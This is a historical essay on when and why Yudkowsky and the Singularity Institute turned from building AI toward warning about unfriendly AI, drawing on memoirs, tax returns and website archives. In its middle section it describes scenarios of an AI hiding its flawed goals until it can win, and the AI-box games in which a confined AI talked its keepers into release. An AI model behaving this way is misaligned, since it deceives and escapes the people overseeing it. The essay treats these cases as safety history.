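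The argument about hardware is sound within limits. It is a reason to learn quickly how to make AI friendly, but a project that starts coding before it has learned this only adds to the danger. The argument is also a reason to slow the production of faster chips, a step Yudkowsky opposed.

In 2008 he thought he should have stopped and rethought everything when he gave up the assumption behind all his plans, that AI was the one technology that couldn't be dangerous. Instead he went back over his old arguments against banning technology and kept his strategy, which was for the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. He blamed this on having changed his mind in small steps, none big enough to suggest that the plan had to change too. The only change of plan he recalled was dropping the open-source project, probably less because of friendliness than because he had become confident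 in a small private team.

His account leaves out how easy he had thought the problem was, which may best explain the hurry. In 1999 he had estimated about a 50% chance that people would do well if AI came first. If good design could raise that chance to near certainty, and one capable person could do the work in eight months, rushing to build AI looked even better than before. Rushing becomes reckless only if it takes longer to learn how to make an AI friendly than to learn how to build one.

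## The argument that unfriendly AI is the default outcome, 2002 to 2003

When Yudkowsky finished *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, he still thought of friendliness as a precaution. He believed that developers who didn't know whether a design was safe should choose one they knew was, but he was not sure that an AI built without this precaution would do anything terrible. By May 2003 he was telling the SL4 mailing list that people who fought over which values to give an AI were fighting over who got to commit suicide.

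His own account of the change is in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He credits it to a single idea, the optimization process.

### Three things that steer the future

In April 2002, when Yudkowsky put a draft of the *Levels* paper online, he thought of intelligence and natural selection as opposites. Evolution has to try everything out in reality, whereas a person can look ahead and try things out in her head. A week after the draft appeared, in *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) told Ben Goertzel that you can apply evolution to anything, but it can't do many of the things human intelligence does.

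A reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether the paper stayed too close to the human mind, since it described how human thinking is organised and proposed nothing different for an AI. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably too hard for human engineers, who wouldn't understand what they were building. In 2008 he called this an excuse. He wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers, but that understanding flight would let them build one in many shapes.

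He credited a science-fiction story he was trying to write with getting him out of this. The plot involved a physical effect that forces a certain outcome but is neither a mind nor a product of evolution. If C is bound to happen, then B, which leads to C, must happen first, and so must A, which leads to B. If the effect guarantees that a letter reaches Paris on Friday, for example, somebody has to write it and then post it, so events unfold as if something had planned the delivery, even though nothing did.

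He had contrasted the first two examples, and the third led him to look for what all three had in common. People, natural selection and the imaginary device each narrow the huge range of things that could happen to a small range of things that do. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

It is close to the definition many AI researchers already used, that intelligence achieves goals, but Yudkowsky thought the difference mattered because people who hear the word "goal" imagine someone who wants something. A person can ask whether her goals are worthwhile, or decide that they aren't what her parents meant to teach her, so it seems natural that a very clever AI would do the same. Nobody would expect the device to reconsider whether the letter ought to arrive. Yet the argument he had relied on until 2000, that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it,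 works only if the AI reconsiders its goals.

### From steering to extinction

He now pictured an AI as a loop. Information comes in, a model predicts what each possible action would lead to, a "utility function" scores those outcomes, and the AI takes the action with the best expected score. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the AI does *a*, U(*o*) is the score of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The argument then goes like this:

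1. A powerful enough optimizer brings about whatever U scores highest.
2. U can score anything highest. Nothing else in the loop favours outcomes that people would like.
3. Almost every possible U gives its highest score to a world without people, because people use matter and energy that could go towards something else.
4. Greater intelligence improves P and leaves U alone. An AI that considers changing U will judge the change by its present U, and will normally reject it.
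5. So a powerful AI kills everyone unless its makers have got U right.

The usual illustration is an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, which LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits to Bostrom in 2003. With roughly human-level intelligence, it might earn money and buy paperclips. It would also try to become more intelligent, because that would help it get more paperclips. Eventually it would use up resources that people need to live, without hating anyone or making a mistake by its own standard.

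The fourth step is the strongest, and it is enough to refute Yudkowsky's old belief that any superintelligence would be good. The third is weaker than it looks, because nobody picks a utility function at random, and programmers would presumably try to write one that includes people. The argument then depends on how often they would fail, and on whether a slightly wrong utility function would be much better than a very wrong one.

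Yudkowsky's best example of a fatal near miss comes from his argument with Bill Hibbard in May 2003. Hibbard wanted AIs to value human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language with the help of experts in human behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that a drug would satisfy this goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the AI would appear to work as long as it couldn't replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. No amount of testing beforehand would therefore be certain to reveal the error. Hibbard began his answer by saying that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that can predict long-term effects. That doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an AI with an excellent model would correctly predict that the mannequins would score higher than people.

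The example also shows how much the argument depends on the AI's power, since a mistake in U is fatal only if the AI becomes too strong to correct before anyone notices the mistake. Yudkowsky assumed it would, because he expected a seed AI to improve itself very quickly. In the same exchange, he told Hibbard that AIs incapable of this were not the kind he worried about, and that he might write off some of the trouble they caused as "ordinary politics".

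He also did not expect people to keep a superintelligence locked up. In March and July 2002, he played a confined AI against two volunteers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, who were supposed to keep it confined. According to Timelines Wiki, both let it out. Two games are not much evidence, but they do count against being certain that no argument could persuade a person to let an AI out.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), rejected the premise, calling "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry because no creature or species, including humanity, is automatically nice. That is true, but people mostly manage to live together because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Caplan also thought that Robin Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI's intelligence would rise suddenly. This is the better objection because it challenges the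 assumption that the AI can't be stopped.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published the essay, a reader called Roko questioned the first step, arguing that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind. His example was a universe with only two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. If the program preferred A it would stay in A, and if it preferred B it would stay in B, so a preference for either state can't explain what it does. Another commenter replied that you can score whole histories instead of single states, and give the program points each time it switches. Roko answered that every agent is then trivially a maximizer of something.

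Roko was right that this makes the claim empty. Calling an AI an optimizer predicts a catastrophe only if the AI cares about the state of the outside world and pushes hard to change it. Yudkowsky granted that many minds are poor optimizers and that human minds are "hacks", but added that "the insight is the insight". He could have said that people would want to build AIs that get things done in the world, and that the better these AIs did so, the closer they would come to the dangerous kind. Roko instead concluded that it was dangerous to commit to building a superintelligent utility maximizer so early, and that people should keep their options open.

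### What the 1997 design would have done

The new idea also led Yudkowsky to see what his own early design for an AI's goals would have done. He had never quite admitted to himself that it would exterminate humanity for no reason. He now thought that, insofar as the design made sense, the AI would have turned everything it could ever reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

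One reader complained that he hadn't explained how this followed. The likely steps can be pieced together from his 1998 argument to the Extropians that a superintelligence should assume some goal has real value, find out which one, and pursue it. Until it found out, it could only do things that would help with any goal.

Suppose the AI has *n* candidate goals, all equally likely, and resources worth *r* if it spends them on the right one. Let *p* be the probability that any goal has real value, and *q* the chance that more searching will identify the right goal if there is one. If the AI picks a candidate and spends everything on it now, the expected value is

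*p* × (1/*n*) × *r*.

If it saves its resources and keeps searching, the expected value is

*p* × *q* × *r*.

So the AI keeps searching whenever *q* is greater than 1/*n*. With a million candidates, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is more than enough to justify this. More computers raise *q* and more energy raises *r*, so the AI collects as much of both as it can. Leaving the Earth habitable for people would mean devoting resources to one candidate out of a million.

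The factor *p* cancels, as it did in his 1998 argument, so here the AI would carry on even if it became almost certain that no goal had any real value. If no goal does, the AI never finds an answer, and the tools it has made out of the planet stay unused.

Yudkowsky had been willing to accept human extinction if a superintelligence judged it right, and he had written about dying while creating something better. This AI would not make any such judgment or create anything better.

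### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. He writes that he concluded he had to stop and admit that he didn't know how to build a safe AI and wasn't ready to write code.

He thought this was unusually hard to say in his field, where people got credit for having a program, or at least for being ready to write one once funded. Someone who said they intended to build a general AI, couldn't yet, and were trying to find out what they were missing looked like everyone else who didn't know how to do it.

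But he thought there was a deeper reason he had not stopped in 2001. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had not really believed that humanity's future could be lost. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, he thought that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that neither being a good person who followed the rules of science nor having the best project in the field would protect him, since even the best project could fail.

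He had earlier argued that going ahead was worth some risk of a fundamental mistake. Looking back, he saw that this risk would have killed him, however clever the argument for it. While he was still ignorant, only refusing to proceed until he positively knew the ground was safe could have saved him. He compared the alternative to finding clever reasons to step where there might be a landmine.

The rule reverses his position of 1999, when he expected a war fought with nanotechnology and was prepared to take any AI he could get. It makes sense if going ahead without knowledge means almost certain death, because then hurrying gains nothing. But it leaves open what to do about other people who go ahead anyway, and he had no good answer to that.

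He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would be self-flattery. He also rejected the excuse that he never had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write it.

### What followed in practice

In January 2001, Yudkowsky planned to hire engineers and start work once the design and the money were ready. By 7 November 2002, when he appealed for a new source of income, his emphasis had shifted to the first steps he considered achievable, which were building a movement and working out as much Friendly AI theory as possible "in advance".

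Yudkowsky still saw AI as the route to superintelligence. A commenter on the 2008 essay quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which he wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered them all his old ideas, provided somebody put up at least a hundred million dollars a year and solved the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration. He thought nobody would, and Moore's Law was "ticking" in the meantime, which was why the institute's name ended in "for Artificial Intelligence".

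In an update of 30 April 2003, he appealed to the SL4 list for programmers and an executive director. According to Timelines Wiki, he hoped to attract the programmers with a book covering both the theory of rationality and how people can practise it.

A message Yudkowsky sent ten days later, on 10 May, helps explain why the institute would look for programmers just after deciding not to write code, and why it would use a book on rationality to find them. Hibbard had complained in *SIAI critique* that the institute's guidelines for other AI projects left their key terms undefined. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem deeply enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. If guidelines couldn't make up for a lack of understanding, the institute had to find or train people who could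 think at that level.

He also told Hibbard that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he didn't have one yet.

Hibbard proposed government regulation as the remedy. He expected wealthy companies and governments to build the most powerful AIs and to give them values such as profit and military power. Yudkowsky thought they would get neither, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He worried most about organisations with enough computing power to produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it, because he thought nobody could produce friendliness that way. The new argument had made him cautious about his own project, but he had no more faith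 in regulators than before. On 29 May, he wrote that people who felt entitled by democracy lacked the "humility, in the face of Nature" to survive the Singularity.

The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and the book apparently became the long series of blog posts on rationality that Yudkowsky wrote later in the decade. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said that his past failures had so far kept him from writing any code. He had spent the time working on better theories of Friendly AI and, more recently, preparing in case somebody else had to take over from him.

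### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to the policy in the same comments. He understood it as solving friendliness before building a powerful AI. He thought this was risky because Yudkowsky would probably miss important things without a concrete design to work on, and because solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would build one first.

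Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was a requirement on the whole design, not a separate module, and that it ruled out large parts of the space of possible AIs. In effect, he conceded part of Legg's first point, because if friendliness can't be separated from the rest of the design, nobody can finish it without working out the rest. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was willing to think through AI designs to learn from them, provided that nobody confused this with trying to build one.

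They disagreed more on the second point. Legg observed that Yudkowsky's group was one of many, was working on a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. He thought its work would probably not matter if it lost the race. Most of the researchers Legg talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts, so he wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it would still "only probably kill us".

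Nesov replied that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan that didn't work. He compared the problem to guessing a key 150 bits long. Somebody who knows the first 100 bits has about one chance in a thousand trillion of guessing the rest. Rushing to find ten more raises that chance a thousandfold, but only to about one in a trillion.

The disagreement comes down to one number. Suppose a careful project has a 1% chance of finishing first, and a 90% chance that things go well if it does. The chance of a good outcome through that project is

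0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009.

A hurried project might have a 10% chance of finishing first. It would do better than the careful one if its AI had more than a 9% chance of turning out well, since 0.10 × 0.09 equals the careful project's 0.009. Legg evidently thought that a hurried but safety-conscious project could achieve roughly those odds. If safety is like Nesov's key, no increase in the chance of finishing first would make up for the haste.

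Neither Yudkowsky nor Tim Tyler, another commenter, had much evidence. Yudkowsky called the problem a "sheer blank wall" that you either get over or don't, and said that you couldn't see it properly until you stopped looking at your rivals. Tyler thought common sense suggested a range of outcomes, some better than others. The mannequins show that a nearly right goal can still kill everyone, but not that every such goal does. Carl Shulman took a position in between, that cutting back on precautions because a rival was more reckless could be correct, but that people went wrong by applying this argument in a biased way.

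When another reader pressed him about competitors, Yudkowsky said that there was an upper limit on how intelligent a person could be and still charge ahead. He was generalising from his own case alone. He hoped that anyone capable of building a superintelligence would see the danger in time and stop, and called this the last thread on which everything now hung. A later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can have different values, and that institutions can push them to do things they would not do on their own.

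Legg is a good counterexample, since he took the danger seriously and helped found one of the leading AI companies. He was also right about the race, because the institute never built an AI and the companies that did weren't waiting for a complete theory of friendliness. The other half of the dispute was about whether their approach is safe, and the outcome of the race doesn't show that it is.

### How far to trust the memoirs

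Yudkowsky published the two essays about six years after the events. *Seq Rerun My Naturalistic Awakening* dates the first to 25 September 2008, and the second followed on 30 September. In the first, he warned that he wasn't sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year". He couldn't stand to read his old writing, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. The essays also belong to the series on rationality, in which he used his own life to teach readers how to change their minds, and a sudden awakening suits that purpose better than a slow one.

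At least one reader, commenting on Overcoming Bias, thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier, and recalled intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". The draft came out in April 2001, so this memory isn't exact either. The reader may have been thinking of the earlier step, when Yudkowsky first accepted that somebody had to design friendliness at all.

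Yudkowsky's dates don't quite agree. He wrote that when he finished the *Levels* paper, he had less than four months left in his old way of thinking. He announced the draft on 7 April 2002, which would put the change before early August rather than in late 2002. These dates agree only if he meant a later version of the paper. He also asked how he had missed something so obvious "for six damned years". Six years from the 1997 design is 2003, although he may have been counting from 1996.

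His messages from the time support the later dates. In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, sent to the SL4 list on 18 September 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) defined both evolution and intelligence as physical processes that produced "nonaccidental" results. Both worked to the extent that they imperfectly mirrored Bayes' theorem, the mathematical rule for learning from evidence. He also defined evolution's "goal" without reference to a mind. These definitions come close to the idea of an optimization process, and are a clear change from the contrast he had drawn in April. But he didn't use the term, give a third example, or mention what an AI with the wrong goal would do. Two weeks later, in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, he announced a new page called "Why Work Toward the Singularity".

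By May 2003, Yudkowsky's messages to Hibbard contained nearly all of the argument, including the claims that AI could destroy the world by accident, that its goal could be wrong in the details, that an AI could behave well until it was able to win, and that the necessary theory was missing. The phrase "optimization process" was in use by May 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

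The memoirs are therefore roughly accurate about what he came to believe and when. They are less reliable about what he thought beforehand, because he described it in terms he learned later. For instance, he wrote that he didn't know in 2001 whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips, but the paperclip example seems to date from 2003.

These messages don't confirm that he had a single moment of insight, or that he decided on the spot to stop. If he did have such a moment in late 2002, it came close to his appeal for money that November. He told prospective donors then that a great deal of work remained, but he didn't tell them that his original design would have killed them, which he may not have known yet.

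## Dating the turn from the institute's public documents

If Yudkowsky changed his mind in about late 2002, the institute did not necessarily change with him. He was one of three directors, and an organisation can keep describing itself in the old way long after its main thinker has moved on. Many later accounts put the institute's change of focus in 2005. The evidence supports several dates between 2002 and the 2020s, depending on which of four things a person means by "the turn":

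1. Purpose: the institute stops giving the building of an AI as its main reason for existing.
2. Danger: it treats AI, and no longer nanotechnology, as the main threat to humanity.
3. Money and time: it puts more work into preventing a bad AI than into designing an AI.
4. Advice: it tells other AI developers to stop or wait, and not just to add precautions.

The evidence consists of tax returns, web pages, announcements and two works by Yudkowsky. One is "Collective Volition", his 2004 paper on what a Friendly AI should do, later renamed *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The other is a chapter on AI for an academic book about global catastrophes. In order of date, the documents look like this:

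| Date | Document | Content | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | Nanotechnology is the likeliest cause of extinction, and AI is the remedy | Danger |
| October 2000 | Institute's website | The institute will build an AI, and the AI will be friendly | Purpose |
| April 2001 | Announcement of tax exemption | The institute will bring about the Singularity itself, and is promoting Friendly AI to other projects | Purpose, advice |
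| 2001 or later | Tax return for 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Purpose |
| June 2001 | Guidelines on Friendly AI | Other projects should add safety features | Advice |
| October 2002 | Redesigned website | A new page on why people should work toward the Singularity | Purpose |
| May 2004 | Institute's bulletin | No risky project may start until someone has proved it beneficial | Danger, money and time |
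| May 2004 | "Collective Volition" | The hard part is a design that doesn't wipe out humanity | Danger |
| 2005 | Three talks | AI and existential risk | Money and time |
| November 2005 | Wikipedia article | Donors fear AI more than nanotechnological weapons | Danger |
| August 2006 | Draft of the book chapter | AI as a global risk | Danger, advice |
| 2008, probably | Tax return for 2007 | The AI must be "safe" and "stable", and the institute will support other researchers | Purpose |

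### The purpose on the tax returns

An American charity has to state its main purpose on its annual return. Timelines Wiki quotes the institute's stated purpose for every year from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and treats this as the mission at the founding on 27 July 2000.

The wording is probably later than that, because a charity completes its return after the year ends. If the institute kept its accounts by the calendar year, it can't have finished the 2000 return before January 2001. The ordinary deadline was mid-May, and charities could ask for extensions. MIRI lists a 2000 return but not its filing date, which should appear beside the signature on the form.

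So the institute probably wrote the sentence at least five months after it was founded. By then Yudkowsky had stopped relying on objective morality, and he was either writing *Creating Friendly AI* or had just finished it. The delay matters less because the institute had already promised a friendly AI on its website in October 2000. Still, the return cannot show that "Friendly" was part of the purpose in July. The Articles of Incorporation might, since they should contain a statement of purpose. The application for tax exemption, which the institute must have submitted before April 2001, might also show this.

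The institute then used the same sentence for seven years. In that time, Yudkowsky came to believe that his original design would have killed everyone, and the institute cancelled its programming language and moved its headquarters across the country. None of this affected the wording, so the returns can't show whether anything changed between 2001 and 2006. Somebody may have copied the sentence from the previous year's form.

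The new statement for 2007 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institute now meant to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" (AI that can think about any subject), support new research and help create a community of researchers. Building an AI was still the first item, and "Friendly" had already conveyed much of what "safe" and "stable" did, so the new words are not strong evidence that the institute had become more worried. They may have come from Ben Goertzel, who became its director of research in 2007 and had co-edited a book on artificial general intelligence.

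Larger changes appear in the later documents. For 2010, the institute added the aim of improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". For 2013, the year it became MIRI, it listed four activities: research, raising awareness, advising people and, last, building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". Going by the institute's stated purpose, the turn came in 2013, about ten years after Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to write code.

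### A website that lagged behind

The Internet Archive first captured the institute's website on 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the incorporation. That month Yudkowsky told Natasha Vita-More that the institute existed to build the superintelligence. In April 2001, in the notice that the Foresight Institute passed on, the institute said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The two statements are consistent, and neither describes the Singularity as something people might need to prevent.

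The October 2002 redesign is more interesting because it came so close to the date in Yudkowsky's memoirs. Yudkowsky announced on the first of the month that the institute had replaced its old introduction to the Singularity with "What is the Singularity?" and "Why Work Toward the Singularity". It also added twelve short articles on subjects including seed AI, activism, nanotechnology, uploading and the impact of the Singularity. Friendly AI was only one of many subjects. If Yudkowsky realised in late 2002 that an AI built to his early design would have exterminated humanity, he did so shortly before or after inviting the public to help bring about the Singularity.

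Eighteen months later, newcomers still read the hopeful version first. The institute's introduction, which Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied that April, compares the Singularity to the centre of a black hole. The comparison repeats Vinge's old argument about the limits of prediction and gives readers no particular cause for alarm.

In 2011 the institute's website still had a page that gave the institute's purpose as speeding up the arrival of the Singularity so that people could enjoy its benefits sooner. When a prospective donor wrote to ask about this, the institute replied that the page was out of date. The page probably dated from the 2002 redesign or earlier.

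Dating the turn by the website alone would put it after 2011, which is clearly too late, because old pages can stay online simply because nobody has rewritten them. New pages are better evidence, since someone had to decide what to put on them, and in those added in October 2002 the institute was still recruiting people to its original cause.

### The bulletin of May 2004

Tyler Emerson, who had been executive director for two months, sent out the institute's first bulletin on 18 May 2004. The copy that survives in an archive of the SL4 list uses the web address intelligence.org, which the institute adopted only in 2013, so someone has since changed at least the addresses.

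Emerson (2004), answering a frequent question in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, gave the institute's reasons for working on AI. The reasons were that AI was easier to start on than connecting computers to brains, that a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI, and that AI would probably arrive first. Anyone who wanted to accelerate the Singularity should therefore accelerate AI, and anyone who wanted to protect the Singularity should work on making AI friendly. The institute would have branched out into other technologies if it could have afforded to.

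Further down, in an update on the institute's own AI project, Emerson announced a policy that suggests the opposite. The institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) "until it has been proven" that the result would be good for all of humanity. The project could "responsibly begin" only once the theory of Friendly AI was complete enough.

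These two passages don't quite contradict each other. A group can want AI soon and still refuse to start before it has a proof, particularly if it expects to have the proof shortly. Emerson reported that the theory of how to build the AI was nearly complete, though much work remained on friendliness. He was already recruiting programmers and had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky. The passages may also date from different times. The redesigned website of 2002 already had an FAQ page, and Emerson may have taken the first passage from it.

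The second passage is the better evidence of a turn. In 1999 Yudkowsky was willing to go ahead even though he saw only a fifty-fifty chance that a superintelligence would treat people well. The institute now demanded proof before starting. Yudkowsky later said he had reached this rule in late 2002, and the institute made it official policy within about eighteen months. It now considered starting without proof a danger to everyone, even if its own people did it.

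### "Collective Volition"

Yudkowsky wrote "Collective Volition" in the same month. According to Timelines Wiki, he noted that its contents were current as of May 2004. The institute announced the paper on its website in August.

In it he proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agreed, rather than follow its programmers' own ideas of what is good. He meant this to leave room for moral progress and to give people no reason to fight over who got to program the AI.

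In the paper he also ranked the parts of the problem by difficulty. He thought keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself was fairly straightforward, at least in theory. Choosing something nice for it to do was harder, and the hardest part was finding any framework that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". In June 2001 he had mainly presented friendliness as a set of features that a competent designer would include. By 2004 he believed that a superintelligence would cause human extinction unless its designers solved a problem that was still open.

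"Collective Volition" is therefore good evidence that the institute had changed its view of the danger, but equally good evidence that it still aimed to build a superintelligence. The paper describes what a superintelligence should do in a level of detail that is only needed if somebody is expected to build one, and the institute was hiring people to do so.

Bill Hibbard had complained that the 2001 guidelines left their key terms undefined, and he thought the new theory was better in that respect. But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he objected that the theory still discounted politics before the Singularity. This was a reasonable complaint, because if nobody should start without a proof, it matters a great deal who can make the other projects wait. The institute's answer was still to have the right people build the AI first.

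### Where the time went

The institute's finances are of limited use for dating the turn, because in its early years almost all of its money went to Yudkowsky. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, found from the tax returns that Yudkowsky received grants for AI research from 2002, the first year Reinhart had figures for, and that the institute began to report its officers' pay as salaries only in 2006. Emerson's bulletin asked major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all for Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary". Since Yudkowsky received the money both before and after he changed his mind, how he spent his time is more useful evidence.

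Yudkowsky's publications changed subject after April 2002. Up to then, he mainly wrote about how to build an AI. He published successive versions of "Coding a Transhuman AI", followed by "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and then the *Levels* paper. *Creating Friendly AI* was the main exception. After *Levels*, he published an introduction to Bayes' theorem in 2003, "Collective Volition" in 2004, and a long essay on what makes a good explanation in January 2005, before turning to global risks. According to the copy of the institute's Wikipedia article in *Yudkowsky*, *Levels* was still the most detailed public account of the institute's AI theory in November 2005.

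The turn appears to have come between April 2002 and the end of 2003, but this evidence covers only what Yudkowsky published. Emerson described an unpublished design far more comprehensive than the one in *Levels*, so Yudkowsky had evidently continued working on how to build an AI. He may have withheld the details because he now considered them dangerous or because they weren't finished.

The institute as a whole took longer to change how it spent its resources. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a 2006 post by an outside observer on Fight Aging!, describes its transformation under Emerson from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group. That puts the change in 2004 or soon after, but a move from research to advocacy doesn't show whether the institute was advocating building AI or warning against it. In 2008, six years after its main researcher had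 concluded that he wasn't ready to write code, the institute also gave a grant to help start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build a general AI.

### What it told other developers

In its guidelines of June 2001, the institute assumed that other AI projects would continue and asked them only to add precautions. Yudkowsky was much more discouraging in May 2003, when he told Hibbard that no guidelines could make up for a lack of understanding. But he said this in an argument on a mailing list, and the institute did not turn it into a public demand that anyone stop.

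The institute's next effort was a campaign for the general public called "3 Laws Unsafe". In July 2004, two days before the release of the film *I, Robot*, it opened a website about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Asimov often wrote stories about how the laws fail. The institute wanted readers to ask whether rules like these could ever make an AI moral.

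Yudkowsky made the case to academics in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, but he had written the chapter well before then. Reinhart lists it among the institute's achievements for 2005, and a Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향* (Yudkowsky, 2006), is labelled as a draft of 31 August 2006. The chapter is therefore evidence of what the institute thought about two years before the book was published.

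He began by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. AI researchers have a reputation for making big promises and failing to deliver. He blamed this on how easily people overestimate what they know about AI rather than on the difficulty of the field, since making a star out of hydrogen is also very hard and astronomers have no such reputation. He had arguably made the same mistake himself in May 2000, when he announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".

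Later in the chapter he argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The chapter treats this simply as a disaster, though when he raised the same possibility in 1998 he thought the superintelligences might be right to do it.

The policy advice had changed much less. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one determined group, a majoritarian one needs most people, and a unanimous one needs everybody. Stopping a technology altogether usually needs everybody, so he considered it impossible. He thought people should ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and which they wanted to have first. This is the same reasoning about the order of technologies as in 1999, except that the AI now had to be Friendly.

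By the fourth test, there was no turn before 2008. Between 2001 and 2006, the institute's advice to developers changed from adding certain features to not building a system until they understood it. The institute did not ask governments before the 2020s to stop everyone from building it. In his March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the kind of unanimous strategy he had once ruled out.

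### Where the 2005 date comes from

In the common short history, the institute started out trying to accelerate AI, moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, and there began to focus on the risks. The sources usually cited for this are Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* article "The Doomsday Invention" and MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, both published at least ten years after the move.

People writing at the time did not describe the move as a change of focus. The Wikipedia article of November 2005, nine months after the move, says the institute relocated because dozens of donors and supporters lived in the area. It gives the institute's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and turning it into software, and says the founders set up the institute after long discussions of the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. An April 2011 copy of the article, *Singularity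 Institute*, begins by stating that the institute was founded "to develop safe artificial intelligence software", which treats safety as an original aim.

The 2005 article also contains the clearest reversal of the old ranking of dangers. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had called nanotechnology "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race". The article describes the institute's main donors as considering rogue AI a greater threat than biological, nuclear or nanotechnological weapons. Although this is an anonymous description of the donors rather than a statement by the institute, it shows that the new view was well established among its supporters by then.

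According to Reinhart, the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk in 2005 at Stanford, at a conference on life extension, and at the Terasem Foundation, a transhumanist organisation. Yudkowsky was also writing for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that year. Someone who learned of the institute through any of these would naturally think of it as a group that warned about AI.

The institute was already discussing the risks before 2005. Reinhart's list of milestones begins that year, so it isn't evidence of earlier silence. Yudkowsky's 2003 talk to the Foresight Institute circulated as an edited transcript titled "Why We Need Friendly AI", and the bulletin and "Collective Volition" both date from 2004. In May 2004 the institute had already made it policy not to start a dangerous project without proof, so it must have known of the danger before it arrived in California in February 2005.

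The date in the memoirs, late 2002, has better support. Yudkowsky gives this date himself, his messages from 2002 and 2003 roughly confirm it, and it fits his later decision to disown everything he had written in 2002 or earlier. However, it dates only his own change of mind. The year 2005 is a fair date for when the institute began regularly presenting AI risk to outside audiences, but it is a mistake to use it for Yudkowsky's change of mind as well, or to suggest that the move contributed to that change.

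### Was it founded to accelerate AI?

The tests therefore give dates about twenty years apart. Yudkowsky's published work turned first, in 2002 or 2003. The institute publicly treated AI as the main danger by May 2004. Building an AI remained its first stated purpose until 2013, and it did not tell everyone else to stop building one until the 2020s. May 2004 is the best single date, because the institute then publicly committed not to build the AI it had been founded to build unless it could first prove that the result would be good.

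The phrase "founded to accelerate AI" is half accurate, in that the founders were in a hurry. They wanted a superintelligence by 2010 or sooner, and as late as 2004 the institute still told readers that accelerating AI was the way to accelerate the Singularity. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that he "spent several years as an accelerationist" who hoped to create AI as quickly as possible.

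The founders meant to build one particular AI with a small private team. The word "accelerate" is misleading because a reader today is likely to imagine a group that wanted faster progress across the whole industry. That was the plan in January 2000, when Yudkowsky hoped to start an open-source AI industry, but he was already moving away from it by the time the institute existed. The word also leaves out why the founders wanted their AI early, which was that they expected a war fought with nanotechnology to kill everyone otherwise.

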